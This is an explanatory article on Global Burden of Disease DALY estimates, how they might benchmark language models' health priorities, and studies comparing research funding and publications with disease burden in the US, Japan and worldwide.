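# Global Burden of Disease estimates as a benchmark for language models' health priorities

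## What are burden estimates, and what does it mean to test a language model against them?

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) is a long-running research programme that estimates how much healthy life the world's population loses to each disease, injury and risk factor. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington coordinates the study. The study's main unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one year of healthy life lost to early death or poor health. Because the unit is the same for every condition, researchers can rank heart attacks, back pain and malaria together by the burden they cause. Governments and charities use such rankings when they argue about where health spending should go.

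Such a ranking can also serve as a benchmark for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models learn from text written by people, who write about health problems for many reasons besides the harm those problems cause. When asked to name the world's worst health problems, a model might therefore rank them by burden or by how much people have written about them. Comparing its answers with the GBD estimates could help show which it does, provided it is clear what the estimates measure and what question the model has to answer.

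### How the DALY works

Health planners traditionally compared diseases by the number of people they kill. A ranking by deaths leaves out most of the harm from conditions that people live with for decades. Depression and disorders of the muscles and joints, for example, rank very low among causes of death, but societies spend heavily on them (Lopez, 2005, *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*). In the early 1990s the World Bank commissioned the first GBD, which covered more than 100 diseases and injuries and ten risk factors. Its researchers used the DALY to put fatal and non-fatal conditions on one scale. This lets planners compare drowning or measles, which kill but leave little disability, with cataract, which blinds people without killing them (Our World in Data, 2026).

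The DALY is the sum of years of life lost (YLLs) and years lived with disability (YLDs):

YLL = deaths × standard life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = people living with the condition × disability weight

DALY = YLL + YLD

The first formula uses the same standard life expectancy for everyone. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) derives it from the lowest death rate of any country at each age. A death at 30 therefore counts as the same number of years lost in Chad as in Japan, because the loss is measured against how long people could live under the best conditions found anywhere, however short lives are locally.

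The second formula counts everyone who has the condition in a given year, whenever it began. Someone who has back pain for twenty years adds to the total in each of those years. The first GBD instead assigned all the future disability from a new case to the year it began. When a condition varies in severity, researchers first divide the cases by severity. For depression, *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders* describes how they estimate the shares of mild, moderate and severe cases and multiply each by its own weight. They also adjust for people who have several conditions at once by multiplying together the fractions of health that remain with each condition. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 in the same person combine to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, slightly less than their sum of 0.5.

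A disability weight reflects people's judgment of how severe a health state is, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts that a panel of ten health experts valued 483 health states for the early GBD. After criticism that the panel was too small, later rounds surveyed more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries. Respondents read descriptions of two people's health and chose the healthier one, and statisticians converted the pattern of choices into weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used the same method to survey 37,318 people in Japan, and produced weights from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at neck level. By those weights, about 177 people with mild anaemia add as much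 to the burden in a year as one person with the spinal injury. Some readers will find that reasonable and others will not, because a DALY count includes a judgment about severity.

The choice of unit can change which disease ranks first, as an invented example shows. Suppose disease A kills 1,000 people a year, at an age when the standard life expectancy gives them 12 more years on average, and kills so quickly that hardly anyone lives with it. Its burden is 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 DALYs, all of them YLLs. Disease B kills nobody, but 150,000 people live with it all year and its disability weight is 0.1. Its burden is 150,000 × 0.1 = 15,000 DALYs, all of them YLDs. Disease B is absent from a ranking by deaths but comes above A in a ranking by DALYs.

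Small changes in the inputs can reverse the order again. If disease A killed young adults with 60 years left to live, the same 1,000 deaths would cause 60,000 DALYs, four times the burden of B. If survey respondents had instead judged B somewhat milder, with a weight of 0.07, its burden would be 10,500 DALYs, and A would have the larger burden even if its victims were elderly.

The real estimates have both features. Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed arteries that starve the heart of blood) and stroke are the two leading causes of death worldwide, but neonatal disorders, which kill in the first weeks of life, rank between them by DALYs for 2023. Low back pain ranks ninth, with 70.4 million DALYs, all from years lived with disability. Disability accounts for only about 10 million of the 193 million DALYs from ischaemic heart disease. Across all causes, early death accounts for a little under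 two thirds of the burden.

### How the GBD divides up the burden

The current round, GBD 2023, gives estimates for every year from 1990 to 2023 in 204 countries and territories. More than 14,000 collaborators in over 160 countries supply, review and analyse data from sources such as death registers, household surveys, hospital records and published studies. Where data are sparse, statistical models fill the gaps, and the estimates are less certain. Each round recalculates the whole series back to 1990 and replaces all earlier estimates.

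*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) sorts causes into four levels of detail. Level 1 has three groups: non-communicable diseases, injuries, and a combined group of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions. Level 2 splits these into 22 clusters, such as cardiovascular diseases or transport injuries. Level 3 lists what most people would recognise as a disease or an injury, such as stroke or road injuries, and Level 4 divides some of these further, such as into ischaemic stroke or pedestrian road injuries. Causes at the same level do not overlap, so their DALYs can be added together. In 2023, non-communicable diseases accounted for 1.80 billion DALYs, the infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional group for 681 million, and injuries for 316 million, for a world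 total of 2.80 billion.

The level matters when testing a model. "Cancer" is a single cluster at Level 2, but Level 3 lists cancers separately, and only lung cancer (grouped with cancers of the windpipe and bronchi) is among the 25 largest causes. A model that ranks cancer near the top of a list of Level 3 causes, such as stroke and diabetes, may be treating cancer as a Level 2 cluster.

Risk factors need a separate calculation because a risk such as high blood pressure kills people through diseases such as stroke. Researchers estimate how much of the burden would not have occurred if exposure to the risk had been at its lowest-risk level, and call this the attributable burden. If a disease causes 1,000 DALYs, and would have caused 700 in a population where nobody had ever smoked, then 300 DALYs, or 30%, are attributable to smoking. To calculate this, researchers need to know how many people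 have the exposure, how much it raises the chance of the disease, what the lowest-risk level is, and how large the total burden of the disease is. GBD 2023 includes 676 pairs of a risk and an outcome.

Attributable burdens overlap. A smoker with high blood pressure may have a heart attack that would not have happened if either risk had been absent, so the same lost years are attributed to both. In 2023, behavioural risks accounted for 808 million DALYs, metabolic risks (such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar) for 507 million, and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million. These figures sum to 1.76 billion, but the burden attributable to all 88 risk factors together was only 1.27 billion, or 45.5% of all DALYs, because many DALYs fall under two of the groups and about 81 million fall under all three. Because of this overlap, the risk factors' shares cannot be treated as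 separate parts of a whole, and a model that divides 100 points among the factors cannot be expected to reproduce those shares.

The table gives the 15 largest causes and the 15 largest risk factors at Level 3 for the world in 2023. The two lists are independent, so a cause has no special connection with the risk factor in the same row. The brackets hold 95% uncertainty intervals. Researchers run the calculation 250 times, each time drawing inputs from their plausible range, and report the middle 95% of the results.

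| Rank | Cause | DALYs, millions | Risk factor | Share of all DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ischaemic heart disease | 193 (176–209) | High systolic blood pressure | 8.4% (6.9–10.0) |
| 2 | Neonatal disorders | 170 (159–183) | Particulate air pollution | 8.2% (6.7–9.7) |
| 3 | Stroke | 157 (141–172) | Smoking | 5.8% (4.8–7.1) |
| 4 | Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 (87.7–112) | High blood sugar | 5.8% (5.2–6.5) |
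| 5 | Diabetes | 90.2 (75.2–107) | Low birthweight and short gestation | 5.2% (4.7–5.7) |
| 6 | Road injuries | 75.3 (59.8–89.2) | High body-mass index | 4.9% (2.5–7.0) |
| 7 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 74.9 (66.2–86.9) | Kidney dysfunction | 3.3% (2.8–3.8) |
| 8 | Falls | 74.3 (58.9–95.0) | High LDL cholesterol | 3.2% (2.1–4.5) |
| 9 | Low back pain | 70.4 (49.7–95.1) | Child growth failure | 3.0% (1.8–3.9) |
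| 10 | Diarrhoeal diseases | 56.5 (43.8–72.7) | Lead exposure | 2.6% (1.9–3.3) |
| 11 | Depressive disorders | 56.0 (38.2–80.3) | High alcohol use | 2.0% (1.7–2.5) |
| 12 | Anxiety disorders | 55.4 (36.4–81.3) | Unsafe sex | 1.8% (1.6–2.1) |
| 13 | Congenital anomalies | 54.8 (44.3–67.5) | Diet low in fruits | 1.7% (0.6–2.7) |
| 14 | Age-related and other hearing loss | 53.1 (37.5–71.6) | Second-hand smoke | 1.6% (1.3–2.0) |
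| 15 | Malaria | 51.6 (21.4–94.4) | Occupational injuries | 1.5% (1.3–1.7) |

The ranking of causes is fairly secure at the top but uncertain in the middle. Six causes have central estimates between 51 and 57 million DALYs, and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. If the other causes stayed at their central estimates, malaria could rank as high as fifth or fall outside the top 25.

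The ranking of causes also depends on which population is counted. In the poorest group of countries, which the GBD defines by income, schooling and birth rates, the leading causes are neonatal disorders, lower respiratory infections and malaria. That group accounts for 41.9 million of the world's 51.6 million malaria DALYs. In the richest group, the leading causes are ischaemic heart disease, stroke and falls. A question that asks a model for the leading causes therefore has no single right answer unless it specifies a population, such as the whole world.

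### Why frequent discussion might pass for importance

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment at each point in an enormous collection of writing, called its training corpus. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that came next more probable. Developers later train the model further to give helpful and acceptable answers. Nothing in the prediction stage distinguishes diseases that people discuss because they do great harm from diseases that people discuss because they are frightening, new or well funded. This leads to the hypothesis that models treat how often a disease is mentioned as a measure of how important it is.

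Linguists and computer scientists have long known that text is a skewed sample of the world, because writers leave out what everyone takes for granted and dwell on the unusual. They call this reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes it as a core difficulty in learning from language which events are likely, because how often people describe an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites a health-related example from the researchers Gordon and Van Durme: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

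The best direct evidence on whether models absorb the skew concerns geography and similar facts. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Their corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch and tested them at intervals. Early in training, the number of mentions best predicted the models' answers. Later the models tended to choose whichever name stood in a particular position in the question. They learned the true comparison last, and only if the training text held enough examples of it. When the researchers reselected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early reliance on frequency became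 much weaker. This is evidence that the uneven mentions caused the reliance, although the researchers acknowledge that reselecting passages also changes what the text is about.

The same sequence appeared in OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. At the earliest available stage of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more famous name is usually wrong. By the end of the main training stage, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models had learned to compare countries by area, but the two smaller ones had not. In the 163-million-parameter models, the influence of frequency weakened but did not disappear, and accuracy remained higher when the correct answer was also the one mentioned more often.

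A model may also give the right figures when asked for them but fail to use them in a comparison. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models for numbers, such as the lengths of individual rivers, and separately asked which of two rivers was longer. Ranking the items by the models' own numbers gave the right order considerably more often than asking for the comparison directly. In pairs that separated the possible influences, models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one. The order of the two names in the question had a stronger effect. The largest models relied more on their own figures, and all the models did so when they reasoned step by step before answering.

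There is less evidence about judgments closer to importance. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in a training corpus of 7.4 trillion word fragments, and asked two models trained on it how popular each was. When the larger model chose between pairs, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper concludes that the models' judgments follow the corpus, and that they follow it more closely than they follow real-world popularity, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. The published correlations support the first claim better than the second, because they compare each ranking with the corpus counts but never compare the models' rankings with the page visits. The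 sample also consisted of the most and least mentioned items of each type, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Among the most mentioned items alone, the correlation was 0.51. Popularity is also a form of attention, so a model can sensibly infer it from how often something is mentioned.

Other findings count against a simple version of the hypothesis. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a vegetable. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent in text, among the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot" but made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Frequency in text had some influence on which answers appeared at all, but little on which was most common. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), a study of typical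 colours, found that very large models overcame some kinds of reporting bias that smaller ones amplified.

The models in the comparison experiments are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and in both studies the larger models relied less on shortcuts. A leading model asked which of two diseases causes more DALYs is therefore unlikely to go by fame alone. The influence of fame is harder to rule out when a model judges importance. Training tends to correct a model that guesses a country's area from its fame, because the corpus also contains the areas and bad guesses lead to bad predictions. The corpus has no true value for the importance of malaria to correct the model in the same way, and a model that reproduces what people chose to stress predicts their text well. But the corpus also contains burden tables and many arguments for taking them seriously, so it is unclear in advance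 which influence is stronger.

### Fact, judgment and decision

Researchers can ask a model three different questions when they test it against the GBD, and a departure from the burden ranking means something different for each. Falls and HIV/AIDS are a convenient pair to compare. Falls accounted for 74.3 million DALYs in 2023 and HIV/AIDS for 45.1 million (39.8–51.1), and the uncertainty intervals do not overlap.

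Whether falls or HIV/AIDS causes more DALYs worldwide is a question of fact. By the GBD's estimates the answer is falls, and a model that answers HIV/AIDS is wrong. But a model's answer to a factual question may depend on which estimates it learned. Lopez's table from the original study ranks depression fourth among the causes of burden in 1990, whereas GBD 2023, with different methods and a different list of causes, ranks depressive disorders 26th for the same year. A model that ranks depression fourth may have learned this from a real publication that later rounds have replaced.

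"Which is the more important health problem?" calls for a judgment. A person who knows the figures could still answer HIV/AIDS, perhaps because it is infectious and could resurge, a consideration the DALY leaves out. If a model gives the same answer, it may be for the same reason or because of decades of writing about HIV, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

The answer to "Where should the next ten million dollars go?" depends partly on what the money can achieve. A large burden that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less of a treatment budget than a smaller one with a cheap remedy. Lopez describes how the World Bank's original project combined burden estimates with research on the cost-effectiveness of treatments and prevention before recommending packages of measures to countries. A model that gives more money to HIV/AIDS than to falls could be making good use of knowledge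 about cost-effectiveness.

It helps to ask the same model all three questions about the same conditions. If it gets the DALYs wrong and its judgment of importance is off in the same direction, ignorance is enough to explain the misjudgment. If it gets the DALYs right and still ranks the conditions' importance by how much is written about them, the frequency hypothesis becomes more plausible, though the model's reasons would still need examining. In the experiments on frequency, Chan and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues asked for facts, and Mozafari and colleagues asked about popularity. None of them asked a model what matters most, or used diseases as the items to compare.

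## Do research money and research papers follow the burden of disease?

The frequency hypothesis predicts mistakes only where the amount of writing about a disease is out of proportion to the harm it does. If text followed burden exactly, a model that ranked diseases by mentions would reproduce the burden ranking, and no test could show which of the two it was using. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared the money and papers each disease receives with the DALYs it causes, and have repeatedly found mismatches. Their results describe the choices of governments and scientists, but scientific papers are also part of the text models learn from.

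### How researchers compare funding with burden

Many of these studies concern the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency and the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The usual method is a regression, which fits a straight line through a graph with one point for each disease:

log(funding) = a + b × log(burden)

Researchers take logarithms so that the few diseases much larger than the rest don't dominate the fit. The slope b shows how fast funding rises with burden. If b is 1, a disease with twice the burden gets twice the money. Researchers call a disease over-funded if it lies above the line and under-funded if it lies below. They also report the share of variance explained, or R², which ranges from 0% if burden doesn't help predict funding to 100% if every disease lies on the line.

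"Over-funded" and "under-funded" here mean above or below what the funder typically spends on a disease with the same burden, which may be far from a proportional share. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 2006 with the World Health Organization's burden estimates for North America in 2004. A condition with twice the DALYs of another typically received only 37% more money. At that rate, a disease with ten times the burden of another gets less than three times the funding. A disease with a large burden can therefore receive much less money per DALY than one with a small burden and still not count as under-funded.

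The table shows nine of the 29 conditions. The fourth column gives each condition's distance from the regression line in dollars, and the last gives its funding per DALY.

| Condition | DALYs, thousands | NIH funding, $ millions | Above or below the line, $ millions | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583 | 2,902 | +2,474 | 4,978 |
| Diabetes | 1,473 | 1,038 | +390 | 705 |
| Breast cancer | 684 | 718 | +258 | 1,050 |
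| Tuberculosis | 10 | 150 | +89 | 15,000 |
| Cervical cancer | 125 | 97 | −113 | 776 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3,048 | 398 | −490 | 131 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1,647 | 67 | −613 | 41 |
| Injuries | 4,484 | 355 | −691 | 79 |
| Depression | 4,564 | 335 | −719 | 73 |

Across all 29 conditions, the NIH spent about $435 per DALY. Cervical cancer received $776 per DALY, but its total funding was still below the $210 million that the regression predicts for a disease with its burden. Depression received $719 million less than the regression predicts, and about $1.6 billion less than it would have received if the same money had been divided in strict proportion to DALYs.

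### Three decades of NIH funding

In June 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe published the study that later work copied, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of burden, according to Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (1999). Funding was unrelated to the number of people who had a disease or newly developed it, and only weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. It was most closely related to DALYs, which explained 39% of the variance.

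Gillum and colleagues found the same order ten years later. DALYs explained 33% of the variance in 2006 funding, YLLs 12% and deaths 8%. Deaths predict funding poorly partly because the NIH spends a lot on conditions that rarely kill, such as schizophrenia ($364 million) and dental disorders ($413 million). The same budget therefore appears moderately related to need when need is measured in DALYs, but hardly related when it is measured in deaths alone.

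They also tried measures of attention. Taken one at a time, the number of newspaper articles about a disease explained 14% of the variance, television news reports 17%, and the income of charities devoted to the disease 24%. Each explained more than deaths did. With only 29 conditions, these differences are uncertain, and the direction of influence is unclear because well-funded research also makes news and attracts donors. A model with both charity income and DALYs explained 41%.

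In 1996, AIDS received $1,664 million more research funding than its DALYs predicted, in 2006 prices. The next largest excess was $346 million, for breast cancer. By 2006 the AIDS excess had grown to $2,474 million. Much of it comes from an NIH policy of devoting 10% of its research budget to AIDS every year, described in IHME's *NIH to use burden of disease data to maximize lifesaving impact* (2016). The $2.9 billion in the table is about 10% of the agency's $28.5 billion budget for 2006. AIDS remained over-funded when Gillum and colleagues used worldwide burden instead of American burden, so its toll in poorer countries does not explain the excess.

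How much AIDS affects the overall result depends on whether the analysis uses logarithms. In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) left them out and compared each disease's percentage of the funding with its percentage of the burden. With AIDS among the 27 conditions, burden explained almost none of the variance in funding. Without AIDS, DALYs explained about 13% on average over the years they studied. Removing almost any other condition changed the result by less than one percentage point. These low figures are compatible with the 33% that Gillum and colleagues reported, because logarithms reduce the influence of an extreme value like AIDS.

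*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that disease burden, measured in DALYs, explained 29% of the variance in NIH funding across 46 diseases in 2019. Funding in 2008 explained 88%, and burden was not a statistically significant predictor once the regression included this earlier funding. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (2022) reports that burden explained a similar share of the variance in funding, 31%, across 38 disease categories in 2017.

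That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because funding in 2008 could itself have reflected burden at the time. Changes over the eleven years are a better test, and the correlation between a disease's change in burden and its change in funding was only 0.08. Drug use disorders' share of American DALYs rose by 58% during the opioid crisis, while their funding rose by 25% after inflation. Dementia's share rose by 4% and its funding by 352%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the dementia increase to a political decision to expand Alzheimer's research from 2016. NIH funding can therefore change quickly, but the largest change in this period had little to do with a change in burden.

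Ballreich and colleagues name HIV/AIDS, digestive diseases and urological diseases as the clearest cases of over-funding, and eating disorders, uterine cancer and psoriasis as the clearest cases of under-funding. Gillum and colleagues put none of those last three among the most under-funded, partly because they ranked gaps in dollars, which makes diseases with a large burden stand out. On a logarithmic scale, diseases with a small burden can stand out as much. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease received about $22 per DALY in 2019 and eating disorders about $42, yet eating disorders lie further below the regression line. Which diseases these regressions identify as neglected therefore depends partly on how the gap is measured.

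By contrast, Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), in *New evidence on the allocation of NIH funds across diseases*, found a strong relation between NIH funding and both deaths and hospital admissions. All these studies are limited by how NIH spending is assigned to diseases. About 55% of it goes to basic science, much of which belongs to no particular disease, and the agency may count one grant under several conditions. Some of the mismatch between funding and burden therefore comes from the accounting. Some may also be good policy, since the Institute of Medicine, which advised Congress on NIH priorities in 1998, wanted scientific opportunity to count alongside burden.

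### The same comparison in Japan

Data from another country help show which mismatches between funding and burden are peculiar to the United States. Nomura, Yoneoka and colleagues (2020), in *Limited alignment of publicly competitive disease funding with disease burden in Japan*, examined 32,204 projects that won public grants in 2015 and 2016, worth about $3.0 billion. A program searched each project's title, abstract and results for some 26,000 disease names and assigned the money to the 22 cause groups at Level 2 of the GBD. The researchers then compared each group's share of the assigned money with its share of Japan's DALYs. They reported no correlation or regression, so the study has no figure equivalent to the NIH percentages.

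Cancers received 28.5% of the money and caused 19.2% of the burden. Digestive diseases were also over-funded, with 7.7% of the money and 3.1% of the burden. The largest shortfall was in musculoskeletal disorders, such as back pain and arthritis, which caused 11.9% of the burden and received 1.0% of the money. Cardiovascular diseases caused 14.8% of the burden and received 8.0% of the money, while self-harm and violence caused 3.0% and received 0.1%. HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections together received about $3 million, or 0.1% of the funding, so AIDS is not the exception in Japan that it is in the American figures.

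These shares are rough estimates. The program identified no disease for half of the funding, so the comparison excludes that half. When six of the researchers classified a random tenth of the projects by hand, they agreed with the program on only 43.8%. They also found it very difficult to classify projects by hand, so not all of the disagreement is the program's error. The twelvefold shortfall for musculoskeletal disorders might well remain with better classification, but the smaller differences are less certain.

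### What happened to research papers

Research papers are closer than budgets to the text that language models learn from, and a count of papers can cover the whole world. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of paper counts with disease burden in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They used PubMed, a database in which librarians tag every medical article with standard subject terms. To match the 5,032 disease terms to 180 GBD causes, they asked the language model GPT-4o, for each of roughly a million possible pairs, whether the term clearly belonged to the cause. For instance, "brain ischemia" belongs to stroke. An article counts towards every cause that its terms match.

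To check the matching, two cardiologists classified the terms for cardiovascular diseases by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 86.1% of the terms, and the older method, which matches terms through hospital diagnostic codes, agreed on 50.5%. Weighted by the number of articles, the figures were 94.9% and 67.0%. In the supplement to an earlier version of the study, *A static research enterprise decouples from changes in the burden of disease*, the older method recognised 43% of the articles in cancer journals as being about cancer, and GPT-4o recognised 98%. Earlier paper counts that relied on diagnostic codes may therefore have understated the amount of cancer research.

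The result was 8.6 million links between articles and causes. These came from 6.7 million separate articles, because one article can have several links, though the abstract describes the links as publications. The articles date from 1999 to 2021, and the main analysis sorts them into 16 cause groups at Level 2.

Over the whole period, cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the research than of the DALYs. Cardiovascular diseases, maternal and neonatal disorders, and respiratory infections had a smaller share. The combined group of diabetes and kidney diseases had about the same share of both. The Japanese grants showed the same tilt towards cancers and away from cardiovascular diseases.

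To follow the mismatch over time, the researchers reduced it to one number a year, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all diseases of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a disease's share of DALYs and q its share of research. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose there are only two diseases, cancer and infections, and each causes half of the burden, but cancer gets 80% of the papers. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If vaccines and clean water then reduce infections to 40% of the burden, the divergence roughly halves, to about 0.10, even though research has not changed.

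The divergence between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, mainly because the burden changed. When every disease's share of research was frozen at its 1999 level, the divergence still fell by almost as much. When the burden was frozen at its 1999 level and research could vary, the divergence did not fall. Declining burdens of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions would alone have cut the 1999 divergence by about three quarters, but rising burdens of non-communicable diseases, especially cardiovascular diseases, added back about a quarter of it.

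The researchers checked whether research responded to burden after a delay by comparing each year's burden with the papers published ten years later, and found no such response. Results were similar for basic, applied and clinical research. Company-sponsored late-stage drug trials matched burden less closely than other research did. COVID-19 was the clear exception to this lack of response. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes it, rose from 3% of research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, as their share of DALYs doubled from about 8% to 16%.

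"Research did not change" refers to the shares of research that went to broad disease groups. Scientists may have moved from one heart disease to another within a group, although a check at Level 3 gave similar results. The frozen-share calculations also don't show what caused the burden to fall. If research on childhood infections led to better vaccines and treatments, it reduced the mismatch by reducing the burden, but the method counts that improvement entirely as a change in burden.

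The paper also projects that if recent trends continue, the divergence will rise from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050, an increase of about 50%. (The abstract gives a rise of a third over two decades.) The paper appeared in August 2025, when the US administration had proposed cutting the NIH budget from $47 billion to $27 billion. A second projection removes all papers that had US public funding and a first author outside the United States. If US funding for such papers ended over five years, the divergence would reach 0.25 instead of 0.20. After twenty years, the loss would undo almost half of the improvement of the past two decades.

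Sub-Saharan Africa would be the most exposed region. US public money supported about 20% of the papers its researchers led, and 41% of those on HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections. The projection probably overstates the loss in the research it covers, because it assumes that no other funder steps in and that none of the affected papers would appear without American money. But it leaves out any cuts to research led from within the United States.

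### Does research respond to need?

Zhou, Garg and Fetzer (2026), using different data, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?*, they linked papers on each disease in each country to that disease's burden there, for 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021. They found that research has become more responsive to burden, though very unevenly from place to place. An earlier version, *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, reports that responsiveness to a country's own burden has more than doubled since 1990, and that the growth in lower-income countries would have been nearly 40% smaller without research funded by philanthropic foundations.

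The difference comes partly from the samples. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to read about 300,000 papers from elite medical journals (Zhou 2025, *How can we … use LLMs to understand whether disease research happens*), whereas Schmallenbach and colleagues used millions of papers of every rank. Zhou and colleagues also asked a different question, which was whether the number of papers about a disease in a given country rises when its burden there grows. That can happen in many countries without changing how the world's research is divided among diseases, because a few rich countries produce most of the papers.

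A 2025 workshop paper by Zhou, Garg and Fetzer lists cardiovascular conditions among the diseases that get outsized attention, but Schmallenbach and colleagues find them under-studied. Elite journals may favour heart disease more than the literature as a whole does, but neither group has tested this. Both groups agree that cancers get more than their share of attention and that maternal and neonatal disorders get less.

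Zhou and colleagues also used more than 3,000 World Health Organization alerts to study how research responds to outbreaks. Research on a disease rises quickly after an alert and stays higher. This response was stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and it is strongest for diseases that kill a large proportion of those infected. The surge in COVID-19 papers was therefore an extreme case of a regular pattern, in which sudden, frightening threats attract research much faster than a slow rise in an everyday disease.

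Research papers can fail to match the burden of disease worldwide even when each country's papers match its own burden. Suppose a rich country has 20% of the world's disease burden and publishes 90% of the world's papers, and a poor country has the other 80% of the burden and publishes the other 10% of the papers. Cancer causes 75% of the burden in the rich country and 25% in the poor one, and each country divides its papers among diseases in proportion to its own burden. Cancer then accounts for 35% of the world's burden and 70% of its papers.

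Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) propose this kind of mechanism in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, which linked the DALYs of 111 conditions to articles in the medical database MEDLINE. Consistent with this, Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the diseases with the most research for their burden tend to be those that weigh most heavily on North America, Europe and Oceania. But local need cannot be the whole explanation. Leiden Madtrics' *Why are global health needs unmet by research efforts?* points out that research also neglects diseases with a heavy burden in richer countries, such as depression. It suggests two further causes: public research concentrates on the same diseases as the large drug companies, and papers on the diseases of rich countries attract more citations.

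### Two famous ratios

Campaigners have often called the imbalance the "10/90 gap", meaning that 10% of the world's health research funding went to diseases that made up 90% of the world's disease burden. The Global Forum for Health Research, founded to promote research on the diseases of poorer countries, coined the phrase in the 1990s. Schmallenbach and colleagues note that scholars have disputed the evidence for these figures.

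The phrase describes how research money is divided among diseases. People can easily confuse it with figures on where the money is spent, such as Zhou's estimate that low-income countries receive 0.2% of global funding for biomedical research. Funding for a Boston laboratory that studies malaria counts towards the 10% in the slogan but not towards Zhou's 0.2%.

The 10/90 slogan does not describe the distribution of papers either. If the diseases behind 90% of the burden had only 10% of the papers, the divergence would be at least 1.76. The measured divergence was 0.18 in 2021, about 60% lower than in 1999, which implies a 1999 value near 0.45. Papers did not match burden across broad disease groups, but the mismatch was much smaller than a 10/90 split would produce.

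More recently, Corpas and colleagues (2026) counted biobanks, clinical trials and papers for individual diseases in a study that also tests language models. They report a 538-fold gap between diseases in the number of clinical trials, without adjusting for burden. If the disease with more trials also caused 538 times as many DALYs, the gap would be the same even though trials were proportional to burden.

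Dividing their counts by their burden figures would create a different problem. They give type 2 diabetes 2.5 million DALYs, whereas GBD 2023 gives all types of diabetes 90.2 million. Type 2 is by far the most common form, so the other types cannot account for the difference. Using the smaller figure would make diabetes appear to have about 36 times as many trials per DALY as using the GBD figure. Their counts are still useful as a measure of attention, as long as the burden figures come from the GBD itself.

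### From research papers to training text

Language models are trained on research papers, and the number of papers on a disease seems to follow its burden more closely than funding does. In *Disease burden and the advancement of biomedical knowledge*, measures of burden explained a large part of the variation in publications between diseases but only a small part of the variation in NIH funding. The large AIDS budget is therefore a poor guide to how much text about AIDS a model was trained on. Paper counts are a better guide but still an indirect one, because a two-page letter counts the same as a long review, and training corpora also include news, textbooks, forums and other text in proportions that developers seldom disclose.

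The fit also depends on how finely one divides the diseases. *Burden of disease and economic evaluation of healthcare interventions* (Catalá-López, García-Altés and colleagues, 2011) compared 477 Spanish studies of the costs and benefits of treatments with Spain's burden of disease. The rank correlation between the number of studies and DALYs was 0.63 across 20 broad groups and 0.27 across 51 narrower categories. Depression caused the most DALYs of the 51, 8.3% of the total, but was the subject of 1.9% of the studies. HIV/AIDS caused 0.8% of DALYs and was the subject of 3.1% of the studies. If training text follows the same pattern, a model that relied on how often diseases are mentioned could do fairly well on Level 2 groups and badly on Level 3 causes.

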